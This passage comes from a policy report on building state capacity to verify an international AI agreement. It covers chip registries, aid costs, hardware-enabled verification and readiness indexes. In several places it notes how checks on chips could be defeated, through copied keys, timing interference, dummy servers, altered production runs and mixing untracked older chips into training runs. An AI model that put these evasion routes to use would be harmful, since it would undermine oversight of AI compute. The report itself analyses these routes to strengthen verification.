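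The agency seems aware of the gap and plans a long-term evaluation of the programme's lasting effects. In January 2026 it listed the ability to strengthen national systems and "monitor and measure progress" among its 17 highest priorities for outside support. *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, a June 2026 statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna on the agency's safeguards report for 2025, still referred to "delay or omission of reporting" by some states, without naming them. That is weak evidence about COMPASS, which has worked with only 11 countries.

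Outsiders can check one result of the pilot. Saudi Arabia, which took part, gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024. The programme may have helped its officials prepare, but the country more likely made the change because it wants foreign reactors. The number of states with the original protocol fell from 32 to 13 between the end of 2019 and June 2025. Saudi Arabia was the only pilot state among the 32, so the others that gave it up did so without the pilot's help.

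A statistical test of COMPASS would need many more states. Suppose aid raised the share of states that report on time from 50 to 80 percent. By the formula used earlier for human trials, researchers would need about 39 states with aid and 39 without it to have a good chance of detecting the effect. An AI programme with a dozen recipients could not provide such proof either, but it could do better than the IAEA at little cost. Before the aid began, a visiting team could pick 100 chips at random from operators' own records and check how many the state's list located correctly. Another team could repeat the check after three or four years. If the share rose from 40 to 95 percent, donors would know that the list had improved, but not how much of the improvement their aid had caused.

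### AI aid in 2025 and 2026

The largest new body for AI cooperation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that he expects it to set technical standards, work with UN agencies and help developing countries adopt AI. He wants aid to follow each government's priorities, such as food security, health, smart cities and digital public services.

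Daws's most relevant proposal for future members of an agreement is to train diplomats from small missions to the UN. A country with nobody who understands compute thresholds would struggle to negotiate one it could accept. Daws discussed evaluation as a matter for the major powers. He suggested that China could take part in the international network of AI institutes and that an independent body might monitor risks from AI systems already in use. He thought political support for an agency to evaluate frontier models before their release was still limited. He did not mention chip registers or export controls.

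The UN's efforts also focus on access to AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, including the gap between rich and poor countries. It covers only non-military AI and has no inspectors or technical aid programme. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. A third of that money would buy about 32,000 H100s at $31,000 each, or more than 300 for each of a hundred countries. Each country would exceed the 100-chip ceiling suggested earlier for reduced duties, and would need a national authority that the fund had not paid for. Donors that give chips should also pay for the work of accounting for them.

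In September 2024 China promised developing countries ten training programmes on AI by the end of 2025. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, including chips, models and applications. Both governments want other countries to use their technology, and neither offer is meant to help a foreign government count chips or supervise the companies that own them.

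Of the three capacities, evaluation gets the most help, through the joint tests that Kenya took part in without having its own institute. Registries get essentially none. For export controls, the useful help comes from outside AI policy. The United States and the European Union have long trained foreign customs and licensing officials to control goods with military uses, and the UN committee on Resolution 1540 passes on requests for similar help. Those trainers could add AI chips to their courses now.

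With no agreement in force, governments have no duties to prepare for, and AI in clinics gives them more to show voters than a chip register does. Even without a treaty, customs training could bring a government more chips, because American licensing officials are now supposed to weigh a country's export enforcement. The IAEA's history is a warning against waiting, since COMPASS began fifty years after the NPT came into force.

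### An aid package for a poor data-centre host

The table sets out a four-year aid package for a lower-income country that has 4,750 H100-equivalents and five data centres, as in the earlier example, but no law on AI chips and no one in charge of them. The costs are estimates, not figures from an existing programme. They are based on $40,000 a year for a local official, which would be a good salary in many such countries, and $1,200 a day for a foreign expert, including travel.

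| Step | Months | What the money pays for | Cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and work plan | 1–6 | Seven visitors for 15 days each, including a sample count of chips | 126 |
| Law | 4–24 | 120 days of foreign legal drafters; a local lawyer for 18 months; consultation and translation | 240 |
| National authority | 13–48 | Three staff from month 13 and eight from month 25; office and travel | 960 |
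| Registry | 13–36 | Software and a secure server; 120 days of mentoring; 60 days of help with the first census | 316 |
| Customs | 25–42 | 80 days of trainers for 12 officers; a resident adviser for a year; equipment and a link to the registry | 486 |
| Evaluation liaison | 25–48 | A share in a regional office for two years; a placement at a testing institute | 230 |
| Repeat assessment | 46–48 | Four visitors for 10 days each | 48 |
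| Management | 1–48 | 10 percent of the above | 241 |
| **Total** | | | **2,647** |

The law comes first because it is the only part donors cannot supply. The estimate of 20 months is close to the 18 months the United States took to pass its chemical weapons law. If the legislature took a year longer, the three staff already in post would cost only another $120,000, but every later step would slip by a year. Until the law passed, the government would have to rely on whatever duties it had written into data centres' leases.

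The authority starts with a director, a lawyer and a database specialist, so that they can help write the regulations they will enforce. The government should keep it out of the ministry that attracts data-centre investors. In 2019 the IAEA found that some nuclear authorities were not independent of operators, which suggests how easily a regulator can fail to be independent in a small country, where few people know the technology and many of them work for the companies it regulates.

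The registry can begin before the law passes, with whatever the five operators agree to report. Mentors from a country that already has a registry would help the staff match the entries with sales records. When the law takes effect, the staff can use their new powers to look for owners who have not reported. Customs training comes next, so that officers have a registry to check each shipment against. The plan trains only 12 officers because it assumes that the government limits the chip trade to one port and one airport.

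The evaluation liaison officer, who would read other countries' test reports, comes last because this work mainly protects the country itself. The estimate uses the earlier figure of $100,000 a year for each of four neighbours sharing an office.

Four years is a reasonable timetable. The COMPASS pilot took two and a half years in states that already had national authorities. ASNR's *Strengthening Nuclear Safety Regulatory Capacity in Africa* (2026) describes a four-year EU-funded project with six African countries, running from December 2024 to December 2028. Chips can arrive much faster, so the country would need resident inspectors at its sites until the authority is working.

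The package costs about 2 percent of the $147 million price of 4,750 H100s. Twenty such packages would cost $53 million over four years, less than 2 percent of the fund that Guterres wants. Even if the estimate is too low by half, money should not be the main obstacle. The packages would need about 14,500 days of foreign experts' time, or some 18 people working full time for four years. Those people may be hard to find, because hardly anyone has yet run a chip registry and the IAEA's model depends on partners who have done the work themselves. COMPASS took on four states in its current three-year cycle. At that rate, serving twenty hosts would take 15 years.

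### Keeping the capacity after the project

Trained staff leave, and if one in five goes each year, only about three of the original eight would remain after four years. Someone who has learned how data centres keep their records could earn several times an official's salary working at one. The IAEA's training figures count people who completed a course, not those who still work in the field, so they don't show how much of the skill lasts.

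Losing a staff member does less damage when someone else knows the job. The authority could train two people for each task and have them write down the procedures, as COMPASS helped Ghana to do. It could also recruit from the customs service or the statistics office, whose staff have fewer offers from abroad than engineers do. Some who leave will go to work for the operators. A data centre that employs a former inspector may submit better declarations, but it may also know better what inspectors overlook.

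Donors can also withdraw. The United States froze its foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, less than six months later. The IAEA says COMPASS needs further voluntary contributions to continue, and it wants donors to make longer commitments to particular areas, such as training. It is also exploring a fund that would take private donations. For AI, the obvious private donors are chipmakers and cloud companies, but a national authority should not depend on gifts from firms it inspects.

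A compulsory fee on chips would be safer. After the fourth year, the authority in the example would need about $500,000 a year for salaries, travel and its share of the regional office. That is $105 for each of 4,750 chips, or about 0.6 percent of what a chip would earn in a year if its owner rented it out continuously at $2 an hour. The law could set the fee at the start, so that income rises with the number of chips to inspect. A country with only a few hundred chips could not finance an authority this way, which is another reason to let such countries manage without one.

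Donors could also pay the whole $2.6 million into a trust account before the project begins. That would protect the work from a change of government in the donor country, but the donor would lose the power to stop paying a recipient that did nothing. Releasing the money in stages, after the law passes and after a sample count confirms the first register, would keep some of that power.

### Whose advisers

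Of the 11 countries COMPASS has helped so far, only Rwanda is low-income by the World Bank's classification. Saudi Arabia, another recipient, is rich enough to have become one of the programme's nine financial donors. Several recipients have nuclear power plants under construction or planned. In 2019 ten parties to the NPT, most of them small or poor, had no safeguards agreement in force and so would not have qualified for the programme.

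This is defensible for verification, because Bangladesh is about to have far more nuclear material than Cameroon, and an hour of training there probably protects more of it. An AI programme should likewise start with data-centre hosts and transit hubs. But donors also have commercial and strategic reasons to prefer one country over another. Russia, a COMPASS partner, is building the first nuclear power plants in Bangladesh and Türkiye, though this does not show that it influenced the choice of either country. American and Chinese firms run nearly all the public cloud regions that have AI chips, so their governments would have commercial and strategic interests in many of the hosts that an AI programme chose.

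The IAEA limits this influence by assessing a country's needs before it looks for partners. Donors who run their own programmes face no such limit. In the year to June 2025, IAEA experts took part in 18 events run by a single American programme, almost as many as the 20 activities COMPASS carried out. Washington or Beijing could withdraw that kind of help at short notice from a country it wanted to punish.

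An adviser who helps set up a registry also learns which companies own the chips, where the chips are and how well the government can find the rest. A host whose data centres belong to Chinese companies might not want an American adviser, and a host with American-owned data centres is just as likely not to want a Chinese one. Under the MIRI draft, an adviser's access to the register would matter little because the American and Chinese governments both receive it anyway, but the adviser would also see weaknesses in the state's enforcement. Under an agreement that kept registers within each state, advisers could pass the contents to their own governments.

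A state can reduce the risk by choosing among several offers, keeping the passwords itself, and having advisers train its staff on invented data. Teams drawn from several countries, like the one in Zimbabwe, make it harder for one government to control what the state hears. Such teams are easier to form for nuclear work, where Zambia and Côte d'Ivoire already have experts to lend. The first advisers on chip accounting would probably come from the countries with the most chips, so the verification body should pay early to train people from elsewhere. Brazil, India and Kenya would be sensible places to start.

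Help from the verification body carries a different risk, because the body would also judge the state. The IAEA uses one questionnaire to evaluate states and to find out where they need assistance. A state that admits it cannot find its undeclared chips may get help, but it also gives its evaluators a reason to doubt its next declaration. Some governments will prefer to keep quiet about such weaknesses. An AI agreement could promise that weaknesses a state reports while asking for help will not count against it for a fixed period, say two years, as long as the body finds no sign of a prohibited training run.

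## Whether verification built into chips can replace state capacity

A poor state would need fewer advisers and officials if its chips supplied the evidence. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts where or how the chip is used. Researchers use the term for location checks and signed reports of what a chip has computed, which give outsiders information, and for limits on use without a licence, which give them control. They also use it for tamper-evident enclosures, which provide neither by themselves but make the other mechanisms harder to defeat.

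These mechanisms are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades 20 ways of governing AI hardware as usable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The grades are one computing researcher's judgment of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

### Location checks

During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a secret number, called a key, inside each chip. It keeps a matching public number, which can confirm that a message came from that chip without revealing the key. Later, a landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit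 on the distance:

greatest possible distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be on Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow response proves little, because network congestion also causes delays.

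This location check is too coarse for a compute registry. It cannot show whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the causeway in Malaysia, and a chip moved from a declared data centre to a warehouse across town would still pass. This imprecision matters less for export controls, which mostly concern what country a chip is in. A landmark server inside each data centre would make the check more precise, but somebody would have to guard the server. The check does not work during shipping, because crated chips cannot respond.

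Location checks are the most mature of the four mechanisms. Ansari grades the software version as near-term. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes location checks among measures the United States could introduce in about a year. It reports that a basic version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. It estimates that the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million for several years. Even at $12.5 million a year, the server network would cost about 60 cents a year for each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips.

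The main weakness is the stored key. If an owner copied it, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Owners may also be able to interfere with the timing of replies or with the landmark servers. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a key. In small tests, this method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but telling apart thousands of chips of one model would be much harder.

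### Signed reports of what a chip has computed

Some chips can already prove which software they are running. When an H100 starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the software in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and signs the fingerprint with a key fixed in the chip at manufacture. A verifier compares the signed fingerprint with that of the approved software.

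Cloud companies sell the feature to customers who want to keep their data private. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that support is still partial. For example, Google rents out protected virtual machines but does not offer the protection to customers who use models through its Vertex AI service.

The verification body for an AI agreement would also need to know how much a chip had computed. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a report that an owner has reason to falsify. The body would have to combine reports from many chips. An H100 at full speed performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If 1,000 chips each report that figure, they may have spent the day serving customers or completed a single training run of 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft would put under monitoring. The reports therefore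 have to show which chips worked together.

Relying on earlier papers, Ansari says that Nvidia's protected mode does not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include all large training runs. Ansari also says that producing reports strong enough for a treaty still needs research. Gomes is more hopeful and thinks protected computing already provides some of the functions that governance needs, or soon will, but says that most hardware does not yet support governance through the chip alone.

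### Limits on use without a licence

A licence works like prepaid credit. The chip leaves the factory with an allowance of operations, which runs down with use. To get more, the owner applies to a licensing authority, which signs a new licence for that particular chip. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Without a valid new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. That is still too much computing power under a low training limit. The 700,000 H100s in the hypothetical gigawatt data centre would still do the work of 7,000 chips after their licences expired. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so they could finish one in less than two days. Under the MIRI draft, an expired licence would have to stop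 the chips completely, and importing states have most reason to fear that version.

Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features, but a licence that a determined owner cannot bypass is much harder to make. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. With up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use at most about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave room for adequate protection, and grades licences enforced by hardware as needing research. Ansari separately grades the power to switch off chips in another country as "speculative", for political reasons.

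### Tamper-evident enclosures

All these functions have to keep working in a building that the chip's owner controls. In a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a small secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case, and all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor. If sensors detect that someone is opening the case, the processor erases its keys. It can also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. After that, the chip can no longer produce a valid signature, and an inspector can see the damage.

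Ansari argues that the case protecting a chip does not have to withstand every attack. Companies and criminals will mostly give up if breaking in costs more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break into one chip, but could not afford to do so for thousands, and the attempts would leave evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle. The greater danger from governments is a hidden change to a whole production run, which would affect every chip in it without breaking any seals.

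In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or tested it against physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, which would be between 2031 and 2034. The approach also depends on having few chipmakers to persuade, an advantage Ansari expects to fade between about 2032 and 2036.

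### Laws and products in 2025 and 2026

The United States has come closest to requiring any of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, periodic location checks and authentication software among the mechanisms the bill might require. An August 2025 text of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would also make exporters report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The bill rules out requiring stronger measures. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that it may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

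Chipmakers' ability to comply has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

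Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which a company spokesperson described to Tom's Hardware as software that customers install to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of the world's AI chips.

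The version of the Act that negotiators accepted in December would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. Exporters might therefore be able to comply without any location function in the chip. Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce next year, which would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

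Under these measures, chipmakers and cloud providers do the work, and the information goes to the US government. As reported, none gives the host country's government access to that information. An AI agreement could use the same technology, but the verification body and the host country would each need their own right to the results.

### What a state would still have to do

If chips report directly to the verification body, the body can compile much of the register itself, so a poor state needs no large staff to do it. The body also depends less on the honesty of the state's officials, because a bribed clerk can alter a register but cannot make a missing chip sign a message. Signed messages are also harder to fake than serial numbers, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. In a 2026 American case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors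 dummy servers with copied labels.

Avellar and Grunewald apply similar reasoning to the US export agency, whose budget and technology they consider inadequate for its existing work. They favour methods that companies can carry out on its behalf. If the richest government cannot staff enough inspections, a government with ten officials has even more reason to want chips that report automatically. But Avellar and Grunewald also say that the methods they favour only detect violations, so someone still has to investigate and penalise them.

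The table goes through a member's duties, assuming that location checks and signed reports both work.

| Duty | What built-in verification removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the register | Most updates for chips that answer | Older chips; owners' names and exact addresses | Matching each chip's key to its entry |
| Count chips on site | Routine counts of chips that answer | Access for inspectors; counts of older chips | Inspections for tampering |
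| Police exports and transit | Following chips after installation | Crates in transit; power to stop and seize | Following up chips that never come online |
| Show what chips compute | Some questions to operators | Checks on customers; access when a report is unclear | Secure connections; protection of trade secrets |
| Find undeclared clusters | Little, though the last reply shows roughly where a missing chip was | Investigators, police and courts | Response to alarms, many of them false |
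| Pass and enforce laws | Nothing | Rights of entry, reporting duties, penalties | A duty to keep chips connected; a ban on altering them |

Chips that reported for themselves would save little staff time. The office described earlier, for a state with 4,750 chips at five sites, would need an estimated 1,300 days of work a year. Self-reporting chips would save the 40 days spent on register updates and the 40 that officials spend attending transfers. Each site would need one visit a year to look for tampering instead of four to count chips, saving another 90 days. But if each chip answered one check a day and one answer in 10,000 failed for innocent reasons, there would be about 173 false alarms a year. At a quarter of a day each, these would take 43 days, and looking after keys and connections might take another 10. The total would fall by only 9 percent, to about 1,180 days, because the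 office would still need its investigators, director, lawyer and database specialist.

The greater benefit is speed. A daily location check would raise an alarm the next morning if 1,000 chips went missing, whereas quarterly counts would be too slow to catch them before they completed a prohibited run. But sixty chips might stop responding because of a power cut, a network fault, a repair or a theft, and the verification body cannot tell which from a distance. For the alarm to be useful, an official with a right of entry has to go and look within days.

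States with unreliable electricity or internet connections would get more alarms. When a whole site goes offline, the cause is usually obvious, but a power cut would also be a good moment to move chips. Sites that keep their computers off the internet for security could not answer outside servers, so a state with many such sites would still need visits.

Built-in checks could nevertheless help states with a few hundred chips. The suggested ceiling of 100 chips for reduced duties under the MIRI draft assumed checks every 90 days. If chips responded to checks daily and somebody resolved each alarm within a week, the same arithmetic would allow about 1,670 chips. The ceiling could then rise to perhaps 1,000, leaving some margin, provided the verification body could also tell that nobody had linked the chips into one cluster. A location check would not detect such linking, because the chips would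 not have moved.

Older chips are a gap in built-in verification, as they are in the records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that engineers cannot add location or licensing functions to chips that lack suitable firmware. Someone could also combine older, unregistered chips with newer, tracked ones to complete a training run above the limit. H100s seem able to run location software after an update, but earlier models may not be able to. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that external equipment might verify older chips, but call it an open question whether such methods can cover every case.

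A country whose first data centre has yet to open could avoid the problem by accepting only new chips, unless it builds up its stock from second-hand ones. For older chips, the verification body could use a low-tech method that Avellar and Grunewald suggest to the United States. It would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips by courier to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to return in time. Removing chips would not disrupt a data centre much, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The host state would need to do little more than let the parcels through.

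### Foreign control over a state's chips

A state that accepted these mechanisms would have to trust the foreign company that designed the chips, set their keys and can change their firmware, as well as the government with power over that company. The risk depends on the mechanism. A location check reveals little more than which region a chip is in, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that it does not expose the data the chip is processing. Signed reports could show outsiders when a government's computers were busy and what software they ran. If the chips needed a licence to run, someone abroad could stop the computers altogether by withholding it.

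Suppose a poor country runs its tax system and hospital software on chips whose licenses must be renewed every month. If the foreign licensing authority stopped renewing them, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute, both services would fail within weeks. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot remotely switch off a member's reactor. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets one government disable other countries' chips.

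*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over claims that outsiders could track its H20 chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its chips, and the regulator's suspicion does not show that the H20 had one. China has its own chip industry and laboratories that can take a processor apart. A country without them would be less likely to find out whether its chips contained a kill switch.

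Supporters can reply that the dependence already exists, because an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But a supplier that misused this power would lose customers, whereas a licensing system would make withholding permission part of someone's job. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches offers some reassurance, but a later law could replace it, and Foster's planned bill shows that at least one of the Act's sponsors already wants licences.

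### Ways to share control

The chipmaker could use a published design for the secure processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that any government's engineers could look for hidden functions. Most poor states have no such engineers, but they could benefit from the work of American and Chinese experts, who would have good reason to publish flaws in each other's designs. However, a published design does not prove that the factory followed it.

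Several governments could hold the licensing keys, so that no single government could stop a country's chips. If five governments held keys and a licence needed three signatures, three would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut the chips down. If one signature were enough, a friendly government could keep a violator's chips running.

A group of African or South-East Asian states could hold one of the five keys, but that would not protect them if three allied governments held the others and acted together. Ansari reports that nobody has prototyped approval by several governments or settled what happens when one does not reply. The company that writes the firmware could also change how the chip checks signatures, so the governments would have to approve its updates.

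Inspectors from several countries could take chips from the production line, cut them open and compare them with the approved design. If someone had altered every chip, one sample would be enough, provided the laboratory recognised the change. If someone had altered only 1 percent, inspectors would need about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. At $31,000 each, those chips would cost more than $9 million, which the verification body could afford for each major chip model but a poor state could not. Few laboratories could do the work, and a state without one would have to rely on other countries' laboratories, as it would for tests of frontier AI models.

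The verification body could monitor a cluster's cables without modifying the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. As the title indicates, the aim is that neither side has to trust a processor the other made. A neutral country could build the gateways, and the host could block any signal from them to the chips. The proposal is still a schematic design, and inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the gateway. That would require more of the visits that built-in verification was supposed to avoid.

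None of these arrangements is ready, and a state that refuses foreign devices may have good reasons. An agreement could let each member choose between chips with built-in reporting and more visits by inspectors, since Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace immature technology. For the state with 4,750 chips, the quarterly visits in the earlier estimate take 120 days of work a year. If the verification body sent its own staff at $1,200 a day, including travel, the visits would cost about $144,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of the price of the chips. But under the MIRI draft's limit, quarterly visits would be too infrequent for the larger sites, so inspectors would have to live near them.

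## Measuring whether a state is ready

How many foreign inspectors a country needs depends on what its own officials can do, and other members will want evidence of that ability before they trust its register. The usual tool for comparing countries is a readiness index, a score or tier that summarises how prepared a state is for a set of tasks. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine of the indexes that deal with AI.

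These indexes measure different things under similar names. General AI preparedness is a country's capacity to use AI, which depends on factors such as broadband, schools and research spending. Governance on paper is the set of laws, strategies and institutes a government has announced. Demonstrated ability means officials have already performed the duty in question, for example by finding a chip where the register lists it or getting inspectors through a gate within a day. A country may have fast broadband and thousands of engineers but no law that admits inspectors, or a model law but nobody to apply it. An AI agreement depends mainly on demonstrated ability, which existing AI indexes cover least.

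### Preparedness to use AI

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, scores 174 countries on how ready they are to adopt AI. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* uses data as of 2023 on four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. For each indicator, the IMF sets the lowest country at 0 and the highest at 1 and places the others in between:

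score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

It then averages the indicators in each area, and averages the four areas.

The IMF's indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the postal service and the number of women who graduate in technical subjects. These are reasonable clues to whether businesses will take up AI, but none concerns chip records, export enforcement or model testing. Some could work against an agreement. Low barriers to trade raise a country's score, so a state that introduced import permits for AI chips might lose points. Taiwan, despite its central role in chipmaking, has no overall score because the IMF lacks enough data on its digital infrastructure.

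The formula also scores each country relative to the others. If a country has 40 internet users per 100 people and the range across countries is 0 to 80, it scores 0.5. If the leading country then rises to 100, the first country's score falls to 0.4, even though its own usage has not changed. An entry test needs a fixed standard. The IMF advises against using the index for ranking because several indicators record people's opinions.

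The latest Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) covers more countries, assessing 195 on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. Earlier editions measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The infrastructure pillar covers whether a country has enough computing power, so a country that hosts data centres could score well on it without knowing who owns the chips. The resilience pillar includes monitoring new security risks, which is closer to evaluation. No pillar covers export enforcement.

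China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th, but Iida and colleagues think 8th is still too low, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. Desk research can evidently misjudge one of the two countries that matter most to an agreement.

### Laws and institutes on paper

Other indexes measure governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators of AI development and of the environment, instruments and effectiveness of governance. China ranked first. The United States fell to second, mainly because it had repealed its 2023 executive order on AI safety and lost marks for legislation. Most of the researchers work at institutes in Beijing, so the United States would be unlikely to accept the index as an entry test, even if the ranking is right.

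High-income countries averaged 48 points for development and 58 for governance instruments, against 24 and 38 for middle-income countries. The middle-income group did slightly better on environment and effectiveness, partly because it is less exposed to AI risks. A simple average of the four pillars would put the groups 10 points apart, half the gap in governance instruments. Zeng and colleagues estimate missing data from past trends and other indicators. This is a normal method for studying broad patterns, but in an entry test it would give a state points for something nobody had observed.

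The same team's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to evaluation, since one of its 12 dimensions is whether a country has a national AI safety institute. Its entry for Argentina on that dimension is a unit the security ministry set up in 2024 to use AI against crime. Argentina scores 27.9 and Switzerland 26.9, although Switzerland took part in five of the ten international statements and meetings the index counts and Argentina took part in none. The police unit is probably part of the reason Argentina scores higher. No dimension covers chip registers or export controls.

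The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) assesses government frameworks and looks for evidence that governments acted on them, but it warns that a country engaged in serious abuses of AI "may still score relatively well" on other dimensions. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* relies on a survey of governments, so it has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States, which did not take part.

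### The World Internet Conference assessment

The most careful document-based assessment, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference, was published in November 2026. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries, and a combined group of three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country using public sources such as laws, official gazettes and regulators' announcements. They counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations and exercises that took place between January 2024 and that date.

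The questions feed into 22 indicators, grouped in six dimensions. On each indicator a country receives one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. Written conditions determine the tier, so the number of yes answers does not. The indicator for registering AI systems works like this:

| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | A registration scheme exists, the public can search it, the law requires AI systems to keep logs, and since 2024 officials have carried out audits and dealt with abnormal behaviour |
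| A | A scheme exists, the public can search it, and officials have carried out audits |
| B | A scheme exists, with at least one of the other elements |
| C | At least one element exists |
| D | None |

A country with an excellent registration law but no audits therefore gets a B at best. On many of the other indicators, too, only countries with a record of action can reach the top tiers, because a country can adopt a rule without carrying it out.

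Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The share of assessments that reached them varied a good deal between dimensions:

| Dimension | Share in S or A | Most common strength | Least common strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
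| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data and supply-chain security (5) |

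Countries are much further along in building institutions than in evaluation, verification and accountability. Progress is also uneven within institutions, the strongest dimension, where 16 countries have stable arrangements for setting standards but only seven have them for funding and staffing their policies.

High-income countries scored best overall, and the other two groups scored about the same, well below them. Upper-middle-income countries most need to strengthen accountability and international cooperation, while the poorer group is especially weak in technical evaluation and accountability. The poorer group's technical evaluation result rests on only 12 assessments, covering three countries and four indicators. Changing one assessment would therefore move the group's share by 8 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the high-income group. India, which has a large technology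 industry, also counts as much as Ethiopia in the group's results.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating the sample as a judgment or ranking of any country, and they do not combine the tiers into country scores. They explain that "no" means only that they found no evidence in the listed sources. A government that publishes little can therefore look the same as one that has done nothing.

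The assessment has two larger gaps for an AI agreement. Its registers list AI systems and governments' uses of them, not chips, and none of the 130 questions concerns the export of hardware. It also gives countries credit for work that companies do. If a domestic developer publishes the results of attacks on its own model, the country gets at least a B for adversarial testing, even if no official could have run the tests.

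### Two instruments of a different kind

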